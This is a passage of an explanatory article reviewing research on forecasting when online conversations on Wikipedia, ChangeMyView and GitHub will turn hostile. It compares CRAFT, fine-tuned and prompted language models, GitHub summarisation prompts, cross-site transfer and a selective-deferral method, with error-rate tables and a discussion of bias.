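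No source gives the true base rate of derailment, partly because it depends on what counts as a conversation. In *Ex Machina*, annotators judged 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments to be personal attacks. If a typical conversation has about five comments, there would be four or five attacks per hundred conversations. Fewer conversations than that would derail in the sense used here, since some contain several attacks and others are hostile from the start.

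On ChangeMyView, the choice of unit makes an even bigger difference. Srinivasan and colleagues counted 22,788 removed comments out of about 4.2 million, or 0.5%. Those removals affected 8,463 of 73,047 posts, or 11.6%, because a single post can attract dozens of comments. These counts include comments removed for any reason, such as being only a joke, so the figures for hostility alone would be lower. Forecasting for whole posts would give a higher base rate and better precision than forecasting for each exchange between users. But the moderator would learn from an alert only that something might go wrong somewhere in a long discussion.

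CRAFT's error rates may also change on a live site, and it is hard to say in which direction. Calmer subjects might mean fewer alerts, but the test conversations were short, and a longer thread gives the score more chances to exceed the threshold. Kim and colleagues point out that the civility checks make the Wikipedia set less natural, because they leave few conversations in which people become rude and then recover. Such conversations are common on real sites, and they are the civil conversations most likely to set off a false alarm.

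### What a stricter threshold would change

Kim and colleagues tested a stricter threshold on ChangeMyView conversations, using a later model that is more accurate than CRAFT. The stricter threshold lowered the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7%, but it also lowered recall from 76.1% to 66.8% and shortened the average warning from 3.9 comments to 3.7. In 10,000 conversations, 1% of which lead to an attack, the change would avoid about 750 false alerts but miss nine more attacks. Precision would rise only from 2.2% to 2.5%.

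A much stricter threshold might do better, but we can't tell how much better from the existing tests. Like the forecaster on the invented forum, CRAFT would need a false positive rate below 0.8% for half its alerts to be right. The Wikipedia test set has only about 420 civil conversations, and 0.8% of those is about three, so one or two unusual conversations could determine whether a threshold appears to meet that target.

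Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil argue that CRAFT works reasonably well across a range of settings, based on its precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under the curve is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the precision on that curve also comes from evenly split data, so a moderator would have to recalculate it for the site's own base rate before choosing a threshold. Imran and colleagues also stress precision on GitHub, where non-toxic conversations vastly outnumber toxic ones.

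### Bias and the single label

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil intended CRAFT to help human moderators find conversations that deserve attention. They caution that an automated system may encode or amplify biases in its training data, and that any public version would need exhaustive checks for them. On ChangeMyView, for example, CRAFT learns from moderators' decisions. If moderators were quicker to remove comments in one dialect or about one subject, the model could learn to treat that dialect or subject as a warning sign. This bias would be harder to find than in the 2018 model, where anyone can look up the weight of each cue.

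The paper's other main caution is about labeling each conversation as either derailed or civil. Real conversations can recover after an attack, or derail more than once. Both datasets end derailed conversations at the attack, so an insult followed by an apology and a finished article would look the same as one that ended the collaboration.

The label also doesn't show when the trouble started, such as whether the second or the sixth comment was the turning point in a six-comment exchange that led to an attack. Labels for each comment would help, but Tran and colleagues think they would be difficult or even impossible to obtain, because people would have to judge at each comment whether the conversation was on its way to derailing.

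## Language models as forecasters on ChangeMyView and GitHub

Language models forecast derailment more accurately than CRAFT does. These programs learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text, and developers can then train them further on conversations with known outcomes. In the 2025 benchmark by Tran and colleagues, the best model correctly classified 71% of ChangeMyView conversations, compared with 63% for CRAFT, but it wrongly flagged 34% of civil conversations. A study of GitHub threads found far fewer false alarms, though its test was easier in several ways.

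### Why earlier scores could not be compared

In 2021, two years after CRAFT appeared, researchers turned to transformers, the newer kind of neural network behind today's language models, which can relate each word directly to the other words in the text. By 2023 they had also built graph networks, which used the reply structure and users' votes as well as the text. Reported scores rose slowly, but it was hard to tell how much of the gain came from better models and how much from different tests.

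Only some tests assumed the model knew how long the conversation would be. CRAFT scored lower in two later papers than in the paper that introduced it. When Tran and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer from 2018, it did significantly better than an earlier paper had reported.

They suspect that the threshold explains some of these discrepancies. CRAFT's developers tuned it on a separate set of conversations, but later papers don't mention doing so. For the six best models in the benchmark, skipping the tuning lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points, which is enough to hide a small improvement or make one appear where there is none.

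The benchmark uses the same conversations, scoring rule and tuning procedure for every model. It covers only models that work from text alone, so it excludes the graph networks. Its main dataset extends the ChangeMyView collection to 2022 and roughly triples its size. Tran and colleagues give the total as 19,578 conversations, while Kim and colleagues, who used the dataset in 2026, give 20,576. The new version leaves out conversations in which users had deleted comments, because the remaining text no longer shows what the participants were reacting to.

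### From "Yes" and "No" to a risk score

BERT and similar models process text but aren't designed to write it, so a developer has to add a classifier, as with CRAFT. A generative language model can answer a question directly. The benchmark's prompt gives the model the role of a moderator and includes the conversation so far, a caution that "sensitive topics do not always lead to personal attacks", and the question of whether the conversation will derail now or at any later point. The model has to start its answer with "Yes" or "No".

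The risk score comes from the numbers behind that answer. Before writing a word, a language model gives every candidate for the next word a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier words. If *y* is the logit for "Yes" and *n* the logit for "No", the risk score is

*r* = *e*ʸ / (*e*ʸ + *e*ⁿ).

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. It is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.73 when the "Yes" logit is higher by 1, and 0.27 when the "No" logit is higher by 1.

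Tran and colleagues fine-tuned the models in the same way as CRAFT and then chose the threshold. Accepting whichever word the model assigns the higher probability is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5. Tuning the threshold raised the accuracy of Gemma2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers), from 67.4% to 71.0%. At 0.5, it would have been only 0.6 points ahead of RoBERTa-large, a much smaller transformer from 2019.

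### Which models lead

The benchmark compares 13 models and averages each model's results over five training runs. The table shows the results for eight of them on the enlarged ChangeMyView set. Accuracy, recall and the false positive rate (FPR) are percentages, the horizon is in comments, and recovery is in percentage points.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Recall | FPR | Horizon | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
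| CRAFT | 2019 | 62.8 | 81.1 | 55.5 | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| BERT-base | 2018 | 65.3 | 70.1 | 39.5 | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 36.1 | 4.2 | +1.6 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 2021 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 36.0 | 4.2 | +1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 34.6 | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 33.2 | 4.0 | +1.7 |
| Phi4 14B | 2024 | 70.5 | 78.4 | 37.5 | 4.1 | +2.0 |
| Gemma2 9B | 2024 | **71.0** | 76.1 | 34.2 | 3.9 | +1.8 |

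Gemma2 had the highest accuracy, but Mistral and Phi4 were within half a percentage point. Of about 3,900 test conversations, Gemma2 correctly forecast about 320 more than CRAFT and about 80 more than DeBERTaV3-large. Smaller transformers such as DeBERTaV3-large had therefore already achieved most of the improvement over CRAFT.

The gains are smaller on Wikipedia. Gemma2 is again the most accurate, at 69.2% compared with 64.8% for CRAFT. Phi4 classifies only about three fewer test conversations correctly than Gemma2 and has a lower false positive rate (29.6% compared with 36.9%), but it also detects fewer attacks.

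These results are for small language models. To save computing power, Tran and colleagues compressed the models and trained only a small set of added weights, which took about ten hours on the enlarged ChangeMyView set. The scores are a poor guide to what a larger or newer model could do.

### Revising a forecast

Tran and colleagues show why forecasts need revising with a conversation that begins "Your entire premise is a non sequitur." A forecaster might reasonably raise an alert there. But the next user calmly explains what they meant, someone else asks a question, and the conversation stays civil. A useful forecaster would lower its risk score after the calm reply.

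Forecast recovery is the share of all test conversations in which a model's score falls back after a false alarm, minus the share in which it falls back after a correct alert. For Gemma2, these shares were 8.4% and 6.6%, giving a value of +1.8.

Since half the test conversations derail, these figures imply that Gemma2 withdrew about half of its false alarms and about a sixth of its correct alerts. Mistral withdrew 47% of its false alarms and only 14% of its correct alerts. Tran and colleagues suggest that Mistral may therefore be the better choice for a live tool such as ConvoWizard.

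CRAFT has the best recovery value in the table, mainly because it starts with so many false alarms to withdraw. It withdrew 43% of them, a smaller share than Gemma2 did. Recovery should therefore be read alongside the false positive rate.

If about half of the false alarms go away without intervention, a system might avoid some of them by waiting. The deferral method of Kim and colleagues is based on this idea.

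Tran and colleagues also tested Gemma2 with only the latest comment as input. Its recovery fell from +1.8 to −4.7, presumably because a single mild comment can make the model classify a tense conversation as safe. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%, so most of the model's accuracy on this dataset seems to come from recognizing individual comments that sound hostile. Some of those comments may be attacks that the moderators missed.

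### Prompting without training

Fine-tuning requires thousands of labeled conversations. *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?* (Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett, 2025) tests whether general-purpose models can predict derailment without it. After every comment except the first, the researchers, who work at Bloomberg, asked each model whether the conversation was derailing or would derail, and required a True or False answer. Some prompts included up to 200 worked examples, and some asked the model to give its reasons first.

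Their main models were the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with a smaller model from each company. They also tried Meta's Llama 3.1. The table compares three of the prompted models with the fine-tuned Gemma2 on the original ChangeMyView set. The false positive rates for the prompted models can be calculated from their accuracy and recall, because half the conversations derail. All figures are percentages.

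| Forecaster | Accuracy | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert in every conversation | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 51.0 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 63.7 | 88.7 | 61.3 | 71.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 64.7 | 89.3 | 59.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemma2 9B, fine-tuned | 71.9 | 76.8 | 33.1 | 73.2 |

Olpadkar and colleagues use F1 as their main measure and conclude that prompting works at least as well as the specialized models from 2019 to 2024. But a high F1 can come from frequent alerts, as with CRAFT. Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 67.0 while raising an alert in nearly every conversation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do better, but would still interrupt about six in ten civil conversations.

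On Wikipedia, GPT-4o has a higher F1 than Gemma2 (73.2 compared with 70.9), but slightly lower accuracy (68.3% compared with 69.2%) and a false positive rate of about 50%.

Frequent alerts also explain much of the extra warning time. On ChangeMyView, GPT-4o-mini gave the longest average warning of the four main models, 5.1 comments, but it raised an alert in about 81% of civil conversations.

One of the false alarms was a Wikipedia discussion in which editors disagreed about whether unverifiable screenshots of exit polls belonged in an article, and argued by analogy with belief in Jesus as the son of God. Olpadkar and colleagues describe such exchanges as passionate but civil, and warn that flagging them could censor legitimate debate. GPT-4o also missed an attack in a discussion about whether a book full of misprints was a reliable source, where the editors had been polite at first and apologized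 for misunderstandings.

A better prompt or a newer model might avoid many of these errors. The prompted models also returned only True or False, so they had no threshold to tune. Tuning one raised Gemma2's score by 3.6 points. None of the forecasters in the benchmark, this study or the GitHub study below is newer than December 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. The scores are for particular models and prompts, so they don't set an upper limit on how predictable derailment is.

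### Generating possible continuations

A developer can forecast derailment by having a language model write possible continuations of a conversation, instead of asking it for a verdict. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation*, fine-tuned a language model to continue online conversations. The model generates several continuations for each test conversation, and their consensus determines the forecast. If eight out of ten turned offensive, for example, the forecast would be derailment. The researchers also tried guiding the continuations with labels that describe the social dynamics of each turn.

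The idea makes sense because language models first learn to write plausible text. It also accounts for the different ways a conversation could go. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan report that the method beat the best earlier results on English derailment benchmarks. However, Kim and colleagues point out that Zhang's team only tested forecasts made immediately before the final comment.

Such a test removes the problem of the unknown horizon. The forecaster gets the whole conversation up to the outcome, including any provocation just before the attack, and can raise only one false alarm per conversation. Because every forecast comes one comment before the outcome, the test can't show whether a moderator would have had time to act.

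The recovery metric helps estimate how much this matters. Tran and colleagues prove that it equals the accuracy a model would have if only its final forecast counted, minus its accuracy under the usual rule, because the two rules disagree only when a model raises an alert and later withdraws it. If only the final forecast counted, Gemma2's accuracy would rise from 71.0% to 72.8%, Mistral's from 70.7% to 73.6%, and CRAFT's from 62.8% to 67.7%. The gap might be larger with thresholds tuned for this easier test. A new method that beats Gemma2's published 71% by two points on such a test may be no better at live forecasting.

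### How GitHub threads turn toxic

Discussions on GitHub are mostly about bugs and proposed changes to code. In their December 2025 study, Imran and colleagues looked for comments that were "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition of toxicity covers more than personal attacks on other participants and can include an outburst against the project itself.

They started with 404 threads that maintainers had locked, mostly after heated exchanges or off-topic comments. GPT-4o identified comments that might be toxic, and two of the researchers checked each one. They dropped threads that were toxic from the first post and those without a visible warning. They then added a few toxic threads found elsewhere, for a total of 159. For comparison, they collected 207 civil threads that users had opened in the same projects shortly before or after the toxic ones.

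The first sign of trouble typically came at the fourth comment, and the first toxic comment at the eighth. The most common cause, in 23% of threads, was software that didn't work or an error message. Technical disagreements caused another 20% and misunderstandings 17%. In one misunderstanding, a user objected that it was "impolite to assume that each user opening an issue is stupid and lazy".

The early signs differed from the toxicity that followed. Annotators found bitter frustration in 43% of the comments that signaled trouble, compared with 25% of toxic comments. Insults appeared in only 6% of the early comments but in 25% of the toxic ones. A forecaster that looks for insults would miss most of the warnings. It could also raise false alarms over words such as "kill", "dead" and "dump", which are ordinary programming terms.

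Individual words are weak evidence of trouble. Terms such as "no" and "not" appeared in 70% of the comments that signaled trouble, but also in 55% of ordinary comments.

### Summarizing before predicting

Imran and colleagues developed a two-step forecasting method. First, a language model summarizes how the participants are treating one another, leaving out the technical content. In a second prompt, the model receives only this summary and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the conversation will become toxic.

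The summary prompt uses least-to-most prompting, which breaks a task into smaller steps, starting with the easiest. The model identifies the main elements of the discussion, sets aside code and technical claims, and notes what each person seems to want. It then looks at rhetorical tactics, changes in tone and sources of tension before writing the summary. One summary describes a user who raises deprecation warnings (notices that a feature will be withdrawn), a colleague who sarcastically asks for an apology, and a reply with a threat to end contributions and block people.

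A moderator can read such a summary and judge whether the forecast is reasonable, which isn't possible with CRAFT's vectors. But the summary may be wrong. In one false alarm, the summary described a discussion of game rules as "confrontational" when the participants were only giving their opinions.

The researchers used Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, two open models from 2024, without further training. They compared their prompt with CRAFT and with an earlier summary prompt that uses worked examples. Each row below shows the best F1 among the four thresholds they tried (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). All figures except the thresholds are percentages.

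| Forecaster | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every thread labeled toxic | none | 43.4 | 100.0 | 60.6 |
| CRAFT | 0.3 | 42.5 | 91.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen, earlier summary prompt | 0.3 | 98.0 | 60.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen, step-by-step prompt | 0.3 | 94.5 | 86.2 | **90.1** |
| Llama, earlier summary prompt | 0.1 | 75.0 | 98.1 | 85.0 |
| Llama, step-by-step prompt | 0.3 | 89.0 | 81.8 | 85.2 |

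CRAFT is a weak baseline here. Its best F1 is lower than a program would get by labeling every thread toxic, perhaps because its developers built it for Wikipedia and Reddit. Comparing the step-by-step prompt with the earlier summary prompt is more informative. The step-by-step prompt did considerably better with Qwen, but with Llama the two prompts performed almost equally when each used its best threshold.

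Removing only the step on changes in tone from Qwen's prompt lowered F1 from 90.1 to 83.1, and removing only the step on sources of tension lowered it to 84.2. Removing either the step on intentions or the step on rhetorical tactics made a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

At a threshold of 0.3, Qwen flagged 8 of the 207 civil threads, a false positive rate of 3.9%. If its false positive rate and recall stayed the same on a site where 1% of threads turn toxic, about 18% of its alerts would be correct, compared with about 2% for Gemma2 on ChangeMyView.

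There are several reasons to doubt that the method is really that much better:

- It makes one forecast per thread, and for toxic threads this comes immediately before the first toxic comment, so it has the same advantage as the generation method.
- The civil threads come from the same projects as the toxic ones, but nobody matched them by subject. Many may be routine bug reports that are easy to tell from a quarrel.
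- The 34 threads in which toxicity came without warning are missing. If the model had missed all of them, recall would have been 71%, not 86%.
- The researchers compared thresholds on the same threads they used for the final scores. For Qwen, moving from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers F1 from 90.1 to 64.4.
- Some of the threads may have been in the models' training data, as Imran and colleagues acknowledge.

A second test used 308 threads that other researchers had collected from 2012 to 2018, of which 65 were toxic. This set may include some sudden outbursts. Qwen's best F1 was 79.7, again at a threshold of 0.3, with a precision of 75.3% and a recall of 84.6%. That is about 18 false alarms in 243 civil threads, or 7.4%, nearly twice the rate in the main test. If 1% of threads turned toxic, about one alert in ten would be correct. Qwen still did much better than the ChangeMyView forecasters, but this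 test, like the main one, reveals when toxicity is about to begin.

Imran and colleagues propose alerting moderators when the score is above 0.7 and having a bot post a reminder about civility when it is between 0.3 and 0.7. But in their main test, only 33% of toxic threads reached 0.7 with Qwen. Moderators would receive few false alarms, but they would not be alerted to most of the threads that turned toxic. Many of the rest would get only the bot's reminder.

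### Moving to a new community

A small forum rarely has thousands of labeled conversations, so it would probably have to use a forecaster trained on another site. In August 2026, Yuan and colleagues published a test of this approach, in which they trained models on Wikipedia, ChangeMyView or GitHub and tested each on the other two sites. Their GitHub set, with 202 toxic and 696 civil threads, is larger than the one in the December 2025 study.

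One study compared RoBERTa-large, trained on text alone, with its own model, which also learns to recognize speech acts. Speech-act labels such as "criticizing" may carry over between sites better than vocabulary does, because programmers and political debaters both criticize people but use different words.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, labeled the training conversations using a list of 50 speech acts. Following its prompt, it labeled each sentence by the meaning a listener would take from it. For example, when a user in a heated exchange wrote "Yeah, you're right, you should definitely be able to redefine terms", the model labeled the sentence as disagreeing and criticizing. The forecaster needs these labels only during training, so a live site doesn't have to run the larger model.

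The table gives two measures for each transfer, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR area). The F1 reported is the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes, and it depends on a threshold tuned on the original site. PR area depends only on how well the model ranks conversations by risk. Guessing gives an F1 of 50 and a PR area of 50, except on GitHub, where the PR area is 23 because fewer threads are toxic. All results are averages over several training set sizes and use each conversation's mean risk score.

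| Trained on → tested on | F1, text only | F1, with speech acts | PR area, text only | PR area, with speech acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView → Wikipedia | 61.0 | 61.5 | 65.9 | 67.1 |
| Wikipedia → ChangeMyView | 49.1 | 51.2 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Wikipedia → GitHub | 59.1 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 54.2 |
| ChangeMyView → GitHub | 58.8 | 60.4 | 42.9 | 48.4 |
| GitHub → Wikipedia | 46.0 | 50.7 | 59.1 | 66.5 |
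| GitHub → ChangeMyView | 34.5 | 34.2 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

A text-only model trained on ChangeMyView does almost as well on Wikipedia as one trained there, with an F1 of 61.0 compared with 61.8. A model trained on Wikipedia does much worse on ChangeMyView, with an F1 of 49.1 compared with 65.1 for one trained there. It still ranks ChangeMyView conversations much better than chance, so the threshold must cause much of the drop, perhaps because a risk score that is unusual among Wikipedia editors is normal in a debate forum.

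The move from GitHub to ChangeMyView is the extreme case, where the transferred models score an F1 of about 34. On an evenly split test set, a program that made the same prediction for every conversation would score 33.3 on this measure. The models' rankings contain some information, but their thresholds are so far off that they barely separate the conversations.

The speech-act labels helped most on transfers to or from GitHub, whose language differs most from that of the other two sites. A version that forecasts only from the speech acts it recognizes did even better on GitHub, with an F1 of 65.5 after training on Wikipedia and 64.2 after training on ChangeMyView. The same version did worse than a text-only model when Yuan and colleagues trained and tested it on ChangeMyView, so ignoring vocabulary hurts performance when the vocabulary is familiar from training.

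A community that uses a forecaster developed elsewhere therefore needs labeled conversations of its own to set the threshold. A few hundred might be enough to correct a threshold as badly misplaced as the one from GitHub. Checking that the false alarm rate is below 1% would take many more civil conversations.

Local conversations would also help reveal misread speech acts. When Yuan and colleagues compared the model's labels for 85 sentences with human labels, agreement on the detailed categories was only moderate. They warn that the labels may carry biases about culture, dialect and community norms. A forecaster trained elsewhere could mistake a group's affectionate teasing for criticism.

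## A forecaster that waits when tension may subside

By the end of a conversation, Gemma2 has withdrawn about half of its false alarms, but a live system would already have sent those alerts. Kim and colleagues built a forecaster that can delay an alert when it predicts that tension will subside. In tests on ChangeMyView, waiting lowered the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7% and left accuracy unchanged at 70.9%. The forecaster also missed more attacks, with recall falling from 76.1% to 68.4%.

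### Estimating risk and deciding to act

With a fixed threshold, the decision to raise an alert depends only on the risk score. Kim and colleagues argue that estimating the risk and deciding whether to act on it should be separate steps, because a good decision also depends on what the next comment might reveal.

Suppose two conversations both have a risk score of 0.65. In one, a user has just asked a pointed question that may turn out to be innocent. In the other, two users have been trading accusations for five comments. The next comment will probably clear up the first case, so waiting makes sense. In the second, waiting would reveal little and might let an attack happen. A fixed threshold can't treat the two differently, because it uses only the score. Tran and colleagues noted in 2025 that a system could in principle consider other factors, such as its own earlier forecasts.

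### Why the score follows present tension

Gemma2, like CRAFT, is trained only on the moment before the final comment. People are often already angry just before an attack, so a model can do well in training by detecting anger, and its score is a poor guide to how a conversation will develop.

The obvious remedy is to train on earlier moments too, which Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) tried with BERT in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*. They cut each conversation at its last three points before the outcome and gave all three versions the same label, with less weight on the two shorter ones. This worked fairly well on Wikipedia, where only 7.5% of the model's forecasts came at the last possible comment, compared with 17.5% under the usual training, and F1 fell by about half a point. On ChangeMyView, F1 dropped to 61.7, well below the 67.3 they measured for CRAFT.

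The researchers blame the ChangeMyView data. A toxicity classifier found toxic language before the final comment in 31.9% of those conversations, compared with 0.1% on Wikipedia. Cutting a mislabeled conversation into three pieces triples the error. Even with perfect labels, many conversations show no early sign of trouble, so a model trained on their openings learns to treat ordinary comments as warnings. When the researchers cut conversations at five points instead of three, false positives rose sharply.

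Kim and colleagues leave the training as it is. They accept that the score mostly measures present tension and add a separate step to predict how the conversation may develop.

### A forecasting game for people

To find out how people decide when to raise an alert, Kim and colleagues turned the task into a game. Nine student volunteers read ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time. After each comment, a player could reveal the next one or guess that the conversation would go awry. Players aimed to reach the end of the civil conversations and stop the others before the attack appeared. Earlier studies had asked people to judge a fixed excerpt, so this was the first human baseline for the live version of the task.

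After a warm-up, each volunteer played two rounds of ten conversations, half of which ended in an attack. Players learned after each conversation whether they had been right, and they could compare scores between rounds. Both rounds drew from the same 84 conversations, but nobody got the same one twice.

In the first round, the volunteers had a false positive rate of 24.4% and a recall of 48.9%. In the second, their false positive rate fell to 15.6% and their recall rose to 55.6%, which gives an accuracy of 70%. Gemma2 had a similar accuracy on the same conversations but a false positive rate of 36.2%, so it caught more of the attacks.

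These percentages come from only 45 judgments of civil conversations per round, so the drop from 11 false alarms to 7 could easily be luck. The gap between people and the model is more secure, because the second-round false-alarm rate is probably below 30% even allowing for sampling error.

### Are people just more cautious?

A simple explanation may be that people apply a stricter threshold, and the error rates don't rule this out. Gemma2 has a recall of 49.8% on the full test set when its threshold is strict enough to lower its false positive rate to 16.6%. The volunteers' recall was about six points higher, but in a round with 45 attacks that difference is fewer than three conversations.

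Kim and colleagues therefore looked at when people raised their alerts, using the model's risk score as a stand-in for tension. People's alerts came at an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.72 for the model's. If people simply needed to see more tension before raising an alert, their average would have been higher than the model's.

People also seemed to raise alerts at different moments than the model did. The score fell after the next comment in 61% of cases where the model raised an alert, but in only 24% of cases where a person did. When the model raised a false alarm and a person chose to wait, the score fell after the next comment 78.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for all of the model's false alarms.

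The researchers conclude that people wait when they sense that a tense exchange is likely to recover. This is plausible, but part of the pattern would appear anyway. The model raises an alert only when its score is above the threshold, so its average score at those moments has to be high, and an unusually high score tends to fall again whatever happens in the conversation. People's alerts came at lower scores, which had less far to fall. The comparison of 78.6% with 71.6% avoids most of this problem because it looks only at moments where the model raised an alert, but the difference is small. The experiment was useful because it gave the researchers an idea they could then test on thousands of conversations.

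### Simulating the next reply

The method, called selective deferral, uses two language models. Gemma2 9B produces the risk scores, as before. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers fine-tuned on ChangeMyView conversations, writes possible next replies. After each comment, the system does the following:

1. It calculates the risk score *r*(*t*). If the score is at or below the threshold *T*, it raises no alert and waits for the next comment.
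2. If the score is above *T*, it generates ten possible next replies.
3. It adds each simulated reply to the conversation in turn and calculates the risk score again. A reply counts as calm if the new score is at or below *T*.
4. It holds the alert if more than seven of the ten replies are calm. Otherwise it raises the alert.

If *c*(*t*) is the number of calm replies, the rule is

alert after comment *t* if *r*(*t*) > *T* and *c*(*t*) ≤ τ,

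where τ (the Greek letter tau) is the deferral parameter, set to 7 in the main tests. A lower τ makes the system hold more alerts. With τ at 10 it would never hold one, since there can't be more than ten calm replies.

In an invented example with an alert threshold of 0.60, a user proposes banning cars from city centers, and another objects that some disabled people need to drive. The first user asks, "Did you actually read my post?" This raises the score to 0.66, so an ordinary forecaster would send an alert. The system instead simulates ten replies. Nine are calm, including an apology for missing a sentence, which lowers the score to 0.42. The tenth is an angry retort that raises it to 0.71. The system holds the alert because more than seven of the replies are calm.

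| Comment | Risk score | Calm replies out of ten | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | not needed | wait |
| 2 | 0.45 | not needed | wait |
| 3 | 0.66 | 9 | hold the alert |
| 4 | 0.48 | not needed | wait |
| 5 | 0.74 | 4 | raise the alert |

The real fourth comment is mild, and the score falls. In the fifth, the first user complains that people like the other user never read before replying. The score is now 0.74 and only four simulated replies are calm, so the system sends the alert. Holding an alert only postpones the decision until the next comment, but the system would have missed the attack if the real fourth comment had been an insult.

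### Fewer false alarms, more missed attacks

The table shows the results on the enlarged ChangeMyView set, averaged over five training runs. All figures are percentages except the horizon, which is measured in comments.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 with its usual threshold | 70.9 | 34.3 | 76.1 | 3.9 |
| With selective deferral | 70.9 | 26.7 | 68.4 | 3.8 |
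| With random deferral | 69.4 | 30.2 | 69.0 | 3.8 |
| With a stricter threshold | 70.0 | 26.7 | 66.8 | 3.7 |
| Average score of the simulated replies | 70.2 | 36.2 | 76.6 | 4.0 |

Deferral leaves accuracy unchanged because it avoids about 150 false alarms but misses about 150 more attacks, in a test set with roughly 2,000 conversations that end in an attack and 2,000 that don't. If 1% of conversations ended in an attack, precision would rise only from 2.2% to 2.5%, as it does with a stricter threshold.

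Random deferral holds alerts about as often as the full system does, but ignores the simulated replies. It loses nearly as many attacks while avoiding only about half as many false alarms. This is the best evidence that the simulated replies help the system choose which alerts to hold. The last row shows that the replies don't help much if a system only averages their scores and compares the result with a threshold.

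Selective deferral has a much smaller advantage over a stricter threshold. At the same false positive rate, deferral catches 68.4% of attacks and the stricter threshold 66.8%, a difference of about 30 attacks in the test set. Kim and colleagues chose the stricter threshold using the test data, which gave it an advantage that no real system would have. Deferral was also more accurate at all nine settings of τ they compared, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. This suggests a real benefit, although all nine comparisons used the same models. Still, a site could get most of the reduction in false alarms just by raising its threshold.

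On Wikipedia, deferral lowered the false positive rate only from 36.7% to 35.3%, and a stricter threshold did at least as well. (The accuracy reported for deferral is 69.2%, but the reported error rates imply about 68%, so one of these figures must be wrong.) According to the researchers, the civility checks on this dataset left few conversations in which waiting could help, so the method might do better on live Wikipedia discussions.

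### What the held conversations look like

In one ChangeMyView thread, users argued about whether it is fair to call Leonardo DiCaprio's dating habits creepy. In the third comment, one user asked, "So what is your opinion?" and suggested that the other user wanted to stop people from criticizing the actor. The risk score rose to 0.65, but nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system held back the alert. The question turned out to be genuine, and the thread stayed civil.

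The system also held back an alert in a thread about religion, where one user had crudely compared God to a comic-book villain and another complained that this added nothing to the discussion. The score was again 0.65, and nine of the ten simulated replies were calm. As the simulations had suggested, the first user then softened the comment, but ended it with a sarcastic "There, that better?" The score fell to 0.47. The other user rejected the new version too, and the next comment was so hostile that a moderator removed it. The score never went back above the threshold, so the system never raised an alert.

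In the religion thread, the system correctly predicted a calmer reply but missed the attack because it looks only one comment ahead. Across the test set, the score fell after 83.5% of held alerts, compared with 55.3% of the model's alerts in general. The system is therefore good at predicting a drop in the score, but a drop doesn't guarantee a civil ending. Looking further ahead would take much more computation. With ten simulated replies at each step, looking two comments ahead would take a hundred replies, and looking three ahead would take a thousand.

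Kim and colleagues suggest that a future system could also raise alerts early, when the simulated replies escalate while the score is still below the threshold. Their two examples show the risk. In both threads, the second comment scored 0.59, just below the threshold, and at most one of the ten simulated replies was calm. An early alert would have caught the attack in the religion thread but would have been a false alarm in the DiCaprio thread.

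The wording of the real replies also suggests what the system is picking up. Replies that followed the alerts it raised more often contained phrases such as "people like you", "you sound like" and "not sure why you". Where it withheld an alert, replies more often contained "would argue that", "would you say" and "use the word", which people use to soften a claim or clarify what somebody meant. The 2018 study of Wikipedia found a similar contrast between blunt second-person wording and hedging in the first two comments.

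### When simulated people are too polite

Kim and colleagues warn that simulated replies carry the biases and social assumptions of the language model that writes them, and that a system may hold back or raise an alert because of replies that nobody would write. They recommend treating the simulations as advisory.

The most worrying bias would be too much politeness, because each simulated reply that is calmer than a real person's makes the system less likely to warn of an attack. One of the paper's Wikipedia examples may show this. An editor deletes another's section on Kepler's third law and hopes that this won't seem confrontational. In all ten simulated replies, the section's author takes it well, and in most of them says thank you. The real author was unhappier than any of the simulated ones, and conceded that the section might not be generally useful but disputed the rest of the criticism.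 The exchange stayed civil, so the system was right not to raise an alert.

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) also found that simulated chats were significantly more positive than human ones in nearly every comparison. The gap was smaller for models trained to reason before answering. Simulated speakers can reinforce one another's positive tone, so simulating further ahead might make the bias worse.

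The bias can also go the other way, toward hostility. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), language models imitated social media users. About 5% of the users' own replies were toxic. Models without examples of a user's past posts wrote few toxic replies, but with such examples, some models, notably Google's Gemini models, wrote them more often than the users did. A simulator that exaggerates hostility would rarely lead the forecaster to hold back an alert, so the false alarms would return.

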